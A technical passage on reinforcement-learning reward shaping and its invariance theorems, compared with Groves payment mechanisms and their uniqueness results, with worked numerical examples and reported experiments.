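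A designer can also move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this S'-redistribution, after the next state s'. In the corridor, a step right from M reaches the goal with probability 0.8, for a reward of 1, so its expected reward is 0.8. Suppose the designer instead gives no reward for reaching the goal and 4 for a failed attempt. The expected reward is still 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the value of stepping right from M is still 0.976.

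The change rewards failure and does not pass the route-sum test. Compared with the original rewards, a learner that succeeds at once loses 1, while one that fails once and then succeeds gains 4 − 0.9 = 3.1. But the learner cannot choose to fail, because chance decides between these routes, and the gains and losses cancel when weighted by their probabilities. In a task with random transitions, a reward change can therefore be neutral without having equal sums along all routes, as long as the learner cannot change the expected sum by choosing a different policy.

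Redistribution, however, depends on the exact transition probabilities. If the floor becomes slippery and a step succeeds only half the time, trying to step right from M has an expected reward of 2 under the altered scheme and 0.5 under the original one. Skalse and colleagues show that wherever the transition probabilities change, a redistribution that was neutral under the old ones can produce any expected reward. Potential-based shaping does not have this weakness, because neither proof uses the transition probabilities.

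Skalse and colleagues also describe every reward change that preserves the optimal policies of a given MDP. A new reward R_2 has the same optimal policies as the old one if and only if there is some function Ψ of the state such that

E[ R_2(s, a, s') + γΨ(s') ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a was optimal under the old reward. The function Ψ is the new optimal value. The bonus of 2 for choosing short meets this condition with Ψ equal to 7.2 at the start, 8 in the middle and 0 at the end. Long gives 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which equals Ψ at the start, and short gives only 7. This condition covers far more changes than shaping and rescaling do, but checking it requires knowing which actions are optimal. Someone who already knows that has little need of a learner.

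Some uses of a reward require more than unchanged optimal policies. Suppose a task can start in A, where the potential is 3, or in B, where it is 10. Shaping changes the return of a run from A from 5 to 2 and the return of a run from B from 7 to −3, which reverses their order. This doesn't affect the learner's choices, because it never chooses between A and B, but anyone who uses returns to compare runs from different starts will get different answers. Skalse and colleagues show that a change preserves all preferences between lotteries over runs only if it consists of positive scaling and shaping with the same potential in every starting state. (It may also change rewards on transitions the learner can never reach.) Such a change is a positive affine rescaling of the return, which multiplies every return by the same positive constant and shifts it by the same amount.

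### Shifts that depend on the prompt

Reward models for text give a simple case with many different starts. Such a model scores a language model's responses to prompts, and developers use the scores as rewards in training. If we treat the prompt as the starting state and the whole response as a single action, the episode ends after one step. The final state has potential 0, so the shaping reward is

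F = γ × 0 − Φ(prompt) = −Φ(prompt).

Since Φ can be any function, a developer can add any function of the prompt to the scores without changing which response is best. For example, if two responses to a prompt score 2 and 1, subtracting 10 from both gives −8 and −9, and the first response is still better by 1.

Developers often train reward models on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. In the usual model of such choices, which Skalse and colleagues also use for comparisons between runs, the probability of preferring one response to the other depends only on the difference between their scores. The shift cancels out of this difference, so no amount of such data can reveal it. This does no harm when picking the best response to each prompt.

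The shift does matter to anyone who compares scores across prompts. In the example, a rule that keeps every response scoring above 0.4 would keep both responses to the first prompt and one response to the second before the shift. After the shift, it would discard both responses to the first prompt.

A shift that depends on the response, by contrast, can change which response scores highest. For instance, adding 0.01 for every word gives a 300-word response an advantage of 2 over a 100-word one, which reverses the order of the scores 2 and 1 if the worse response is the longer one. The same distinction holds if the language model writes one word at a time instead of producing the whole response in one step. The state is then the prompt plus the text so far, and a developer can shape the reward with any potential Φ of that state that is 0 once the response is complete. The discounted sum of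 the shaping terms is still −Φ(prompt), whatever the model writes.

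## Checking the conditions on which the guarantee rests

### How the episode ends

Both proofs require a potential of 0 in every state that ends an episode. A potential that comes from a formula or a trained network will rarely be 0 there unless the designer sets it to 0. Suppose the potentials in the two-route problem are still 3 at the start and 10 in the middle, but 30 instead of 0 at the end. The short route now earns 5 + 0.9 × 30 − 3 = 29. The long route earns 6 on the first step and 8 + 27 − 10 = 25 on the second, so it is worth 6 + 0.9 × 25 = 28.5, and the short route becomes optimal.

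Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, traces the failure to the final term of the telescoping sum, which is γ^N Φ(s_N) for an episode of N steps. The learner's actions affect when the episode ends and, in many tasks, where it ends. In the example, the final potential adds 27 after one step and 24.3 after two. This gives short an advantage of 2.7, which is more than the 2.2 by which long was ahead.

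Grześ's example has two end states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. The learner prefers the one with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

Dropping the shaping reward on the last step, as Grześ had suggested in earlier work, only moves the problem back a step. With the potential of −20 in the middle, entering the middle state gives −21, and the last step no longer offsets this. Long is then worth −21 + 7.2 = −13.8, while short is worth 5. Setting the final potential to 0 works because the last step then cancels whatever potential the previous state had.

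The condition also applies when a time limit cuts an episode off. Suppose every episode stops after one step. Short earns 5 and long earns 0, so short is now the better choice. But with a potential of 10 in the middle state, the shaped rewards are 2 for short and 6 for long. Under Grześ's rule, the middle state's potential is 0 in an episode that stops there and 10 in one that continues. Long's shaped reward is then −3, which is 5 less than short's, the same difference as without shaping.

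This assumes that nothing after the cut-off counts. Some programs treat the time limit as an interruption and add an estimate of what the last state would have been worth. Under shaping, the correct estimate for the middle state is −2. With the usual potential of 10, long is worth 6 − 1.8 = 4.2, which is correct. With a potential of 0, it would be worth −3 − 1.8 = −4.8, and the learner would wrongly choose short. A designer therefore has to know how the program handles the time limit before setting the potential.

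### A constant for every step

Designers often give a learner a small penalty at every step so that it finishes sooner. If the penalty is 3, short is worth 5 − 3 = 2 and long is worth −3 + 0.9 × (8 − 3) = 1.5, so the optimum flips again. Any penalty above about 2.44 has the same effect.

This is the same failure as before, because a charge of 3 on every step is equivalent to a potential of 30 in every state, including the final state. Short leads by 0.5 in both cases. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that Sun and colleagues' 2022 analysis of constant shifts left out the condition on final states.

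To make the charge neutral, the designer would have to take 30 on the last step instead of 3, because 30 is the discounted total of the charges if the learner carried on forever. Short is then worth 5 − 30 = −25 and long is worth −3 + 0.9 × (8 − 30) = −22.8, so long is again ahead by 2.2.

Some per-step rewards are harmless without this correction. Müller and Kudenko use a grid world in which the agent can finish only by reaching the goal. Either a reward of 1 at the goal or a penalty of 1 for every step makes the shortest path optimal. In other tasks, the constant defines the objective. In their Cart Pole task, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and receives a reward of 1 for every step before the pole falls, so subtracting 1 from every reward would leave nothing to learn. A language model's bonus of 0.01 per word is also a constant per step if each word is a step.

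### Scaling the reward of a learner that hedges

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant preserves the best action, but many learners do not simply take the best action. Skalse and colleagues consider a policy that chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's optimal value and T is a temperature that sets how random the choice is. At T = 1, the learner in the two-route problem chooses long with probability

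e^7.2 / (e^7.2 + e^5) ≈ 0.90.

If the designer doubles the rewards, the gap between the two values grows from 2.2 to 4.4 and the probability rises to 0.99. Shaping lowers both values by 3, so the gap stays at 2.2 and the probability at 0.90.

A related policy maximises the reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the learner spreads its choices. Its action values obey a Bellman equation in which a soft maximum, T log Σ e^(Q/T), replaces the ordinary maximum, where T is the temperature. Lowering every action value in state s by Φ(s) lowers the soft maximum by exactly Φ(s), so the second proof still works. Multiplying the rewards by c has the same effect on the policy as dividing T by c, so a designer who rescales the rewards by c must also multiply T by c to keep the behaviour unchanged.

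Developers often penalise a language model for moving away from a reference model, usually in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With a penalty weight of 1, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to e^score times its probability under the reference model.

If the reference model gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 to the two responses with scores of 2 and 1, the best policy chooses the first with probability 0.40. Doubling the scores raises this probability to 0.65, making the first response the more likely one. Subtracting 10 from both scores has no effect. Doubling the weight of the penalty along with the scores leaves the probability at 0.40.

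### Potentials that depend on more than the state

A designer's advice is often about actions, such as "go left here", and a function of the state can't always express such advice. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes a series of attempts to allow more general potentials, one of which was flawed.

In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan let the potential depend on the action, with the shaping reward γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a). The telescoping sum then leaves −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. Suppose the designer recommends the action long by giving it a potential of 4 and everything else 0. Long loses 4 on its first step, so it is worth 3.2 and looks worse than short, which is worth 5. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore had the learner add Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions, which gives 7.2 for long and 5 for short.

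Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 guarantee for potentials that change over time holds if the shaping reward uses each state's potential as it was when the learner arrived there. Suppose the middle state's potential is 10 when the learner enters, and the designer then retrains it to 20. If the shaping reward subtracts 20 instead of 10 when the learner leaves, long is worth 6 + 0.9 × (8 − 20) = −4.8, which is less than the 2 that short is worth.

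Harutyunyan, Devlin and two co-authors combined the two extensions in 2015 so that a designer could supply any reward as advice. While the program learns the task, it also learns a potential from the negative of the advice, and it applies the shaping reward that the changing potential produces. The four researchers claimed that the program need not add the potential back if the potential starts at 0 for every action.

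Behboudian and colleagues showed that this claim is false. The learner has to add back the current potential, not the initial one. Suppose the advice is a reward of 3 for choosing short. The potential for short starts at 0 but moves to −3 as the program learns, so the shaping reward for short becomes 0 − (−3) = 3. Short is then worth 8, as if the designer had added the bonus directly to the reward.

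The error had gone unnoticed because the 2015 experiments tested only good advice. In a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, for example, the advice rewarded moves to the right and down. Behboudian and colleagues repeated this experiment and also found faster learning. They then corrected the method, but good advice no longer sped up learning in the corrected version. They proposed a simpler method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which biases the learner's choices towards the advice at first and reduces the bias to 0 during training.

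### Bonuses that the learner pays back

To encourage exploration, many agents are given bonuses for novelty or surprise, which researchers call intrinsic motivation. Such a bonus depends on everything the agent has seen so far, so it is not a function of a single transition. It can also distract the agent. When researchers put a screen showing random images in a simulated maze, an agent rewarded for surprise stayed to watch it.

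Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, turn such bonuses into shaping by letting the learner collect them as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracting them all, adjusted for the delay. If the learner receives 4 for entering the middle state, it loses 4/0.9 = 4.44 on the next step, which discounts to 4 at the start. The added rewards therefore have a discounted sum of 0 on every route. Once the learner is in the middle state, it loses 4.44 whatever it does next, provided that it cannot leave before the deduction.

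This works for bonuses that depend on past and present actions. It can fail for bonuses that depend on the learner's future actions, such as most "empowerment" bonuses, which reward the learner for reaching states where its actions will have a large influence.

A more general version subtracts each bonus from the learner's reward after a fixed number of steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. A designer can also normalise the bonuses by subtracting their running average before adding them to the reward. Otherwise the last step always brings a heavy loss, and the learner may at first learn to avoid ending the episode.

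Forbes and colleagues tested eight schemes in a small maze where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earns 1 at the goal, and the episode stops after 640 steps if it fails. The bonus for being in a square shrinks each time the agent visits that square during an episode, but it still gives the agent a reason to dawdle. Each scheme ran for 10 million steps. These are the results for the largest bonus, with γ = 0.995:

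| Scheme | Training steps to convergence | Average episode length at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | did not converge | 634.8 |
| Bonus, no repayment | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repayment at the end | did not converge | 634.7 |
| Repayment at the end, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repayment after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Repayment after 10 steps, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
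| Repayment after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| Repayment after 1 step, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

Without repayment, the agent took about 25 more steps than it needed. All the schemes with repayment have the same optimal policies as the task itself, but under one the agent hardly ever reached the goal, and under another it settled on a 51-step route. Forbes and colleagues report the spread between 16 parallel workers, so small differences in the table may mean little.

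In a second test, the agent walked along a cliff to a goal 13 steps away. It found the best route in about 500 episodes without a bonus, but took about 4,000 to earn similar rewards with an unrepaid novelty bonus.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, much harder test on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player who moves at random almost never scores. The baseline was an agent with a standard novelty bonus and no later deduction to offset it.

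Subtracting the bonuses at the end of the episode failed completely. The deduction for a bonus has to grow by a factor of 1/γ for each step of delay, and an episode could last 4,500 steps, with γ = 0.99 for the bonuses. The final deduction was therefore around 10^19. In one run of each version, normalised and unnormalised, the agent learned to stand still and never scored.

Repayment after one step did better, but both versions still scored significantly below the baseline over ten runs each (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031). PIES, which removed the bonus by halfway through training, did well at first and then declined as the bonus disappeared. Its final score was also below the baseline, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.059).

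In the same paper, Forbes and colleagues proposed a method that does not require a bonus to be offset later. It adjusts a bonus only if the bonus would change which action is best, and then by just enough to prevent that. In the two-route problem, a bonus of 2 for short would stay as it is and a bonus of 3 would fall to just under 2.2, though neither resulting bonus is potential-based shaping.

The calculation uses the true values of 5 and 7.2, which the learner does not have. The practical version uses the learner's current estimates, and its guarantee depends on those estimates becoming accurate and on training settling on a stable policy. In a comparison on a single game, over 20 runs, a variant that phased in the adjustments during training scored significantly higher than the baseline (p = 0.038). The basic version also had a higher average than the baseline, but Forbes and colleagues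 claim a significant gain only for the variant.

### How quickly the learner reaches the optimum

Bahrpeyma treats as separate questions whether a solution to the shaped problem also solves the original and whether the shaped problem is easier. The first has clear theoretical answers under stated conditions, but the second has only limited ones.

One difficulty follows from Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial estimates: the effect of shaping on learning must depend on what the learner's estimates were to begin with. (Devlin and Kudenko showed that the equivalence breaks down for potentials that change over time, even though the optimal policies survive.)

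With the optimal values as the potential in the two-route problem, short earns −2.2 and each step of long earns 0. Suppose all the learner's estimates start at −5 and it tries short first. Its estimate for short rises towards −2.2 while its estimate for long is still −5, so it keeps choosing short. It tries long only when it explores at random, and the first such attempt moves the estimate for long only towards 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5.

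If the estimates start at 5 instead, every action turns out worse than expected. The learner then tries all of them, often several times, which takes a long time in a large task.

Müller and Kudenko found both problems in a 25-by-25 grid, using the optimal values as the potential, which is the best potential a designer could give the agent. The agent soon learned to reach the goal when its initial estimates were 0, but it had not converged after 100,000 steps when they were −1 or 1.

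Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except those that end an episode. Adding 5 in the two-route problem changes the reward for short to −7.2 and the rewards for long to −0.5 and −5. The learner whose estimates start at −5 now lowers its estimate when it tries short. When it tries long, its estimate stays at −5, since −0.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = −5. It therefore prefers long after trying each action once. By Wiewiora's equivalence, adding 5 to the potential has the same effect as raising all the initial estimates to 0.

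Müller and Kudenko tested the effect of shifting the potentials by a constant in a grid world, with three different initial estimates and five runs for each setting. When the only reward was 1 at the goal, the agent learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched the initial estimates. When each step cost 1 instead, the matching constant worked in some runs and failed in others. It lowered the potentials by about 20, so ending an episode in any way earned about 20 extra. Some agents kept going back to a place where they had once run out of time. Setting the potential to 0 at the end of an episode preserves the optimal policy, but here it also misled the agents early in training.

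The choice of constant also mattered for agents that estimate values with a neural network, which were tested over ten runs per setting. In Cart Pole, shaping by the angle of the pole sped up learning when the constant lowered the step rewards or left them unchanged, but the agent barely learned when the constant raised them. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and each step carries a penalty of 1. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential. The agent solved the task reliably with only two of the settings they tried, the unshifted potential and one shifted to add 1 to each step's reward. The second, which cancels the step penalty, gave the best policies.

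Even a potential that ranks the states correctly can discourage progress when the steps are small. With γ = 0.9, a move that raises the potential from 9 to 9.5 gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 9.5 − 9 = −0.45. The reward would be positive only if the potential rose by more than 1. Müller and Kudenko therefore use potentials that grow exponentially, so that each step forward raises the potential by a large enough proportion to outweigh the discount.

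## Comparing the two terms and their uniqueness theorems

In the two-route problem with potentials of 3, 10 and 0, shaping adds −3 to the value of either route over a whole episode. The first shaping reward is −3 for short and 6 for long, which by itself seems to favour long strongly, and h_i has no similar feature. Shaping is easier to compare with h_i if we imagine that the learner picks a complete policy before it starts, much as a member of a group sends in a single report.

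Fix the start state s_0 and let the payoff of a policy π be V^π(s_0), its expected return from there. Shaping changes this payoff to V^π(s_0) − Φ(s_0). In a Groves mechanism, agent i's report leads to some outcome x, and its payoff is W_i(x) + h_i(v̂_−i), where W_i(x) is i's own value for x plus the value that the others report for it. Both payoffs have the form

U(c, e) + k(e),

where c is the agent's own choice and e is whatever the agent does not choose. For the learner, e is the start state and k(e) is −Φ(s_0). For agent i, e is the list of the others' reports and k(e) is h_i(v̂_−i).

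In the two-route problem, k(e) is −3 and the long route is still 2.2 better than the other. In the three-agent project, the Clarke pivot rule makes k(e) equal to −7 for agent 2, and honesty is still 3 better than stopping the project.

The amount k(e) can vary with e. If agent 1 reported 9 instead of 6, h_2 would be −10 instead of −7. Similarly, if the learner can start in a state with potential 3 or one with potential 10, every policy loses 3 from the first state and 10 from the second. If the two starts are equally likely, every policy loses 6.5 on average.

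We can therefore check a reward change and a payment in the same way, by holding e fixed, varying the agent's whole choice, and seeing whether the expected total of the addition changes. The bonus for choosing short and the equal refund in the three-agent project both fail this check because their expected totals change with the agent's choice.

### Changes that preserve every best response

Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, asks which payoff transformations preserve the players' best choices in every game. In these games, two or more players each choose a strategy, and the combination of strategies determines everyone's payoffs. A transformation applies a function to each payoff, and the function may differ for each player and each combination. A player's new payoff for a combination can depend only on that player's old payoff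 for the same combination.

A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against what the others do, and the others may choose by lottery. Tewolde proves that a transformation preserves the best responses in every game if and only if it has the form

new payoff = α_i × old payoff + c_i(the others' strategies),

with α_i positive and the same for all of player i's payoffs. These are also the only transformations that preserve the Nash equilibria of every game, which are the combinations where everyone plays a best response. Tewolde calls them positive affine, although the added amount need not be constant.

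A small example shows why other changes fail. You choose Up or Down, and an opponent plays Left or Right with equal probability. Up gives you 3 against Left and 0 against Right, while Down gives you 2 against either.

| Change to your payoffs | Up against Left, Right | Down against Left, Right | Average for Up | Average for Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Add 10 when the opponent plays Left | 13, 0 | 12, 2 | 6.5 | 7 |
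| Triple everything | 9, 0 | 6, 6 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Triple only when the opponent plays Left | 9, 0 | 6, 2 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Cube everything | 27, 0 | 8, 8 | 13.5 | 8 |
| Add 1 to Up | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2.5 | 2 |

Down is the best response in the first three rows and Up in the last three. Cubing is the least obvious failure because it keeps the order of any two payoffs. Up is still best against an opponent certain to play Left, and Down is still best against one certain to play Right. But when the opponent could play either, the best response depends on how much Up gains over Down if they play Left and how much it loses if they play Right. Cubing changes the gain from 1 to 19 and the loss from 2 to 8.

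The proof rules out such cases in stages. The function cannot depend on the player's own strategy, because in some game two strategies would have payoffs close enough for that dependence to reverse their order. It must also be increasing. Finally, equal steps in the old payoff must produce equal steps in the new one, whatever the starting point and whatever the others do, so the function must be a straight line whose slope does not depend on the others' strategies.

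If the strategies are reports, the agent-independent term fits Tewolde's form with α_i = 1 and c_i = h_i. Tewolde's games have finitely many strategies, as when members report in whole pounds, but h_i cancels even if there are infinitely many possible reports. The result also covers an agent who can only guess what the others will report, because it allows the others to randomise.

Shaping also fits if the strategies are policies and the other player is chance, which picks the start state. The added amount is −Φ(s_0), and α_i is a positive constant that multiplies all the rewards. Shaping would not fit if the strategies were single actions and the payoffs were immediate rewards, because it adds different amounts to short and long on the first step.

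Tewolde's theorem concerns transformations that work in every game. Other transformations may also work for a particular game or a narrower class of games. Learning problems and Groves mechanisms are both narrower classes, so each needs its own proof that no other transformation is neutral.

### When the task can be anything

*Reward Shaping*, a chapter of online course notes, traces the result that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies to Porteus in 1975. Ng and colleagues proved it again in 1999 and added a converse. If an added reward does not come from a potential, then for some transition probabilities and task rewards, the learner's best policy under the added reward is suboptimal for the original task. A designer who knows nothing about the task can therefore be sure of preserving optimal policies only if the added reward comes from a potential.

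Part of this result has a short proof. Suppose an added reward has an expected discounted total of D(π) under each policy π, and D is not the same for all policies. If the task's own reward is minus half the added reward, policy π is worth −D(π)/2 before the addition and D(π)/2 after it, so the addition reverses the ranking of policies. An addition that is neutral for every task reward must therefore have the same expected total under every policy.

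A bonus of 1 on short changes the better choice in a task that gives a reward of −0.5 for short and 0 for long. Long is better by 0.5 without the bonus, and short is better by 0.5 with it.

This argument holds the transition probabilities fixed, so some additions that do not come from a potential are also harmless. For example, the redistribution in the corridor that rewarded failed attempts is harmless for any task reward as long as a step succeeds 80% of the time. Ng and colleagues also let the transition probabilities vary, which rules out such additions.

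Jenner and colleagues show that potential-based shaping is still the only neutral addition when the designer has certain kinds of partial knowledge about the transitions. But Skalse and colleagues describe a much larger set of changes that preserve the optimal policies when the designer knows the task completely.

### When the valuations can be anything

The corresponding theorem for payments concerns which payments make honesty a dominant strategy when the organiser always picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. Green and Laffont proved in 1977 that only Groves payments do, provided that members may have any valuation, or at least any continuous one. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, extended the result to much smaller sets of possible valuations.

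Holmström sets up the problem in a way that resembles the shaping problem. He writes any transfer to agent i as the externality term plus a remainder g_i, which may depend on everyone's reports, including i's own. Honesty is a dominant strategy when g_i is 0. He then has to show that adding g_i keeps honesty dominant only if g_i does not depend on agent i's report, which makes it an agent-independent term.

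The argument with half the added reward does not work here, because nobody can choose payoffs that oppose g_i. Before g_i is added, agent i's payoff is W_i of the chosen outcome, and under the mechanism an honest report always maximizes this payoff. Holmström's proof uses small misreports instead.

Suppose an organiser can supply any quantity q of a good at a cost of q²/2, and the only user values it at v per unit. The total value vq − q²/2 is highest at q = v, so the organiser supplies a quantity equal to the reported v. Under the externality term alone, a user whose true v is 4 gets a payoff of 16 − 8 = 8 by reporting truthfully. Reporting 4.1 instead gives 16.4 − 8.405 = 7.995, which is 0.005 less.

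If the organiser now adds 0.2 times the report to the payment, the lie earns the user an extra 0.02, four times what it costs. Cutting the rate to 0.02 does not help, since the user can report 4.01, which gains 0.0002 and costs 0.00005. A lie of size ε always costs ε²/2, while its gain is proportional to ε, so a small enough lie is profitable. If the payment instead falls as the report rises, the user gains by under-reporting. Honest reporting is therefore optimal only if the remainder does not vary with the user's report.

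Holmström extends this from neighbouring reports to all reports by requiring the set of possible valuations to be smoothly connected. This means that a smooth path within the set joins any two valuations, and that the values of the relevant outcomes change at a bounded rate along it. The remainder has zero slope almost everywhere on such a path and cannot jump, so it is the same at both ends.

Any convex set of valuations, meaning one that contains every weighted average of two of its members, meets the condition. Assuming that valuations are concave, for example, therefore gives an organiser no new payments that work. Holmström regarded this as bad news because Groves payments generally fail to balance the budget, and such assumptions provide no alternative.

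Uniqueness depends on smoothness as well as connection. In Holmström's counterexample, one agent's valuation has a sharp corner at the outcome that the mechanism selects. A small lie then reduces the agent's payoff by an amount proportional to the size of the lie, so a modest reward for higher reports does not make lying worthwhile. Honesty is still a dominant strategy, although the payment is not a Groves payment. In *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains*, Yoon (2020) credits Carbajal with a necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness, published in 2010.

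Side by side, the two results look like this:

| | Added rewards | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Proved by | Ng and colleagues | Green and Laffont; Holmström |
| What may vary | Transition probabilities and task rewards | The members' valuations |
| What has to survive | The optimality of the best policies | Honesty as a dominant strategy |
| The only additions that pass | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | h_i(v̂_−i) |

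### What extra knowledge allows

A seller can produce a good for 2 and knows that the only buyer values it at either 1 or 3. The efficient rule is to sell only if the buyer reports 3. Suppose the buyer pays p if they get the good and nothing otherwise. A buyer who values the good at 3 has no reason to report 1 if p is at most 3, and a buyer who values it at 1 has no reason to report 3 if p is at least 1. Truthful reporting is therefore optimal at any price from 1 to 3.

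Only a price of 2 is a Groves payment. The externality term is the seller's cost, counted as −2 if there is a sale and 0 if there is not, and h_i must be the same in both cases. At a price of 2.5, h_i would have to be −0.5 with a sale and 0 without one, so it would depend on the buyer's report.

If the buyer's value could also be anything between 1 and 3, the freedom would disappear. At a price of 2.5, a buyer who values the good at 2.2 would report a value below 2 to avoid the sale. At 1.5, a buyer who values it at 1.7 would claim 3, and the seller would spend 2 on producing a good worth only 1.7 to the buyer. Yoon uses a similar buyer, whose value can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and changes over time, and finds that only the dynamic version of Groves payments works.

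Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025), in *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces*, work out how much such gaps allow the remainder to vary with the outcome when there are finitely many outcomes. The remainder may penalise an outcome A relative to another outcome B by at most the smallest loss in total value from switching from A to B, across all valuations for which A is efficient. Here, failing to sell to a buyer with a value of 3 loses 1, and selling to one with a value of 1 also loses 1, so the price can be up to 1 above or below the Groves price of 2.

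This freedom can be worth a lot to a seller. In an example from Prasad and colleagues, bidder 1 offers 5 for item A, bidder 2 offers 3 for item B, and bidder 3 offers 1 for item A. The auctioneer knows beforehand that bidder 1 wants only one of the items and values it at 4 or more, but not which one. The pivot rule charges bidder 1 a price of 1, because the others would get a total value of 4 without bidder 1 but get 3 when bidder 1 takes part.

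The auctioneer could instead charge bidder 1 a flat 4 for whichever item it wins. Bidder 1 still has no reason to lie, because both items have the same price and the only one it can use is worth at least 4 to it. No Groves payment could charge more than 2 here without sometimes charging bidder 1 more than its item is worth. The flat charge is not a Groves payment, because its remainder is −7 if bidder 1 wins A and −5 if it wins B, whereas h_1 would have to be the same for both.

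Prasad and colleagues point out that gaps also arise when bidders can only bid in fixed steps. The US Federal Communications Commission, for example, has experimented with having bidders click on boxes to place bids. In the example with the quantity q, if the user's value must be a whole number, the smallest possible lie lowers the user's payoff by 0.5. The organiser could then add any amount up to 0.5 per unit of the report.

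Added rewards gain the same sort of freedom. In the two-route problem, a bonus of 1 for the short route is harmless because it raises that route's value from 5 to 6, and the long route is worth 7.2. If the reward on the long route drops from 8 to 6, the long route is worth 5.4. It is then still the better choice without the bonus, but the bonus makes the short route better. The same happens if the reward stays at 8 but the first step of the long route reaches the middle state only 75% of the time and otherwise ends the episode with no reward, since 0.75 × 7.2 is also 5.4.

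The bonus changes the best choice only when long is worth between 5 and 6, which happens when the final reward is between about 5.56 and 6.67. A designer who knows that the final reward is at least 7 knows that long leads by at least 0.9 × 7 − 5 = 1.3, and can add any bonus below 1.3 without changing the best choice. Prasad and colleagues derive the same kind of limit for payments.

Such additions are safe only if the knowledge behind them is accurate enough. If the designer is wrong about the final reward and it is really 6, the learner learns to take 5 instead of 5.4. If a seller sets a price of 2.9 and the buyer's value turns out to be 2.5, they lose a sale worth 0.5 to the two of them together. Potential-based shaping and h_i do not carry this risk.

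### Where the likeness ends

The common form omits most of what makes shaping useful. In that form, a good potential for the middle state and a bad one both appear as −3, although the first guides a learner towards the better route and the second away from it. A one-off payment such as h_i has no intermediate steps at which to give guidance.

The term h_i is also money that someone has to pay or receive. A shaping reward transfers no money, so its designer can set the potential of the start state to a million without having to balance a budget. A large potential may still make learning slower or less stable.

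Members of a group may also be able to avoid h_i by staying out of the mechanism, but a learner cannot avoid −Φ(s_0) by ending the episode at once. Even if the task includes an action that does this, shaping changes the value of a policy that takes it by the same amount as every other policy's.

An organiser must set h_i without using agent i's report, whereas a designer of shaping rewards may use anything known about the task, even the optimal values. This is because the learner has no private valuation to report, and its actions do not change a potential fixed in advance.

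The two settings also differ in how e is determined. The start state is drawn at random, but the others' reports come from people with their own interests, and h_i may vary with those reports. In the auction with bids of 18, 21 and 24, the refund rule pays the highest bidder a third of 18. If that bidder persuades the lowest bidder to bid 20, the refund rises from 6 to 6.67, while the price and the lowest bidder's own refund stay the same. A small bribe would therefore leave both of them better off. The neutrality of h_i means only that agent i cannot gain by changing its own report while the others' reports stay fixed.

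Finally, multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant is neutral, but nothing in h_i corresponds to this. The constant α_i in Tewolde's theorem multiplies a player's whole payoff. In a Groves mechanism, that payoff includes the agent's own value for the outcome, which the organiser cannot scale. Scaling only the payment breaks truthfulness, as halving the externality term did for agent 2. Tripling that term would charge agent 1 a total of 9 for a project that it values at 6, so agent 1 would misreport to stop the project.

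### A theorem or a shared form

Structural analogy is the weakest of the three kinds of correspondence that Garrido-Merchán recognises. The strongest is definitional identity, where two models are the same object under different names. Exact reduction falls between them and requires a theorem that provides a map preserving values and solutions.

By this standard, the neutrality of the two terms is more than an analogy. Treating each policy as a single choice preserves its expected return, so the same policies are optimal. Shaping then adds an amount that the agent's choice cannot affect, as h_i does, and one line of algebra shows that any such amount cancels when the agent compares its choices. This is a theorem about both terms, though a very simple one that works in only one direction. The −3 that remains is not enough to recover the potential of the middle state.

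The uniqueness results are not connected in this way. The one for shaping can't be derived from Tewolde's theorem by treating policies as strategies, because Tewolde's proof requires games in which every payoff can take any value, and the returns of different policies depend on one another. For example, suppose a learner starts in one of two states with equal probability, chooses action a or b, and then stops. If choosing a in both states returns 1 on average, and the two policies that choose a in one state and b in the other return 2 and 3, then choosing b in both must return 2 + 3 − 1 = 4.

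Holmström's theorem concerns another restricted class, in which the payoffs always peak at the honest report. It therefore does not apply to tasks with arbitrary rewards, nor does the shaping theorem apply to payments. Both proofs work by finding an alternative from which the agent loses less than it gains from the added term. For shaping, one can choose a task in which the better policy is only slightly better, whereas for payments one must find a false report so close to the true one that the agent loses almost nothing by lying.

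## Several learners: difference rewards and shaping

Two robots collect samples from two sites. Site A is worth 10 and site B is worth 6, and a second robot at the same site adds nothing. The team scores 16 if the robots split up, 10 if both go to A and 6 if both go to B. Each robot learns separately, so the designer has to choose a reward for each one.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, propose rewards of the form

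g_i(z) = β[G(z) − D_i(z_−i)].

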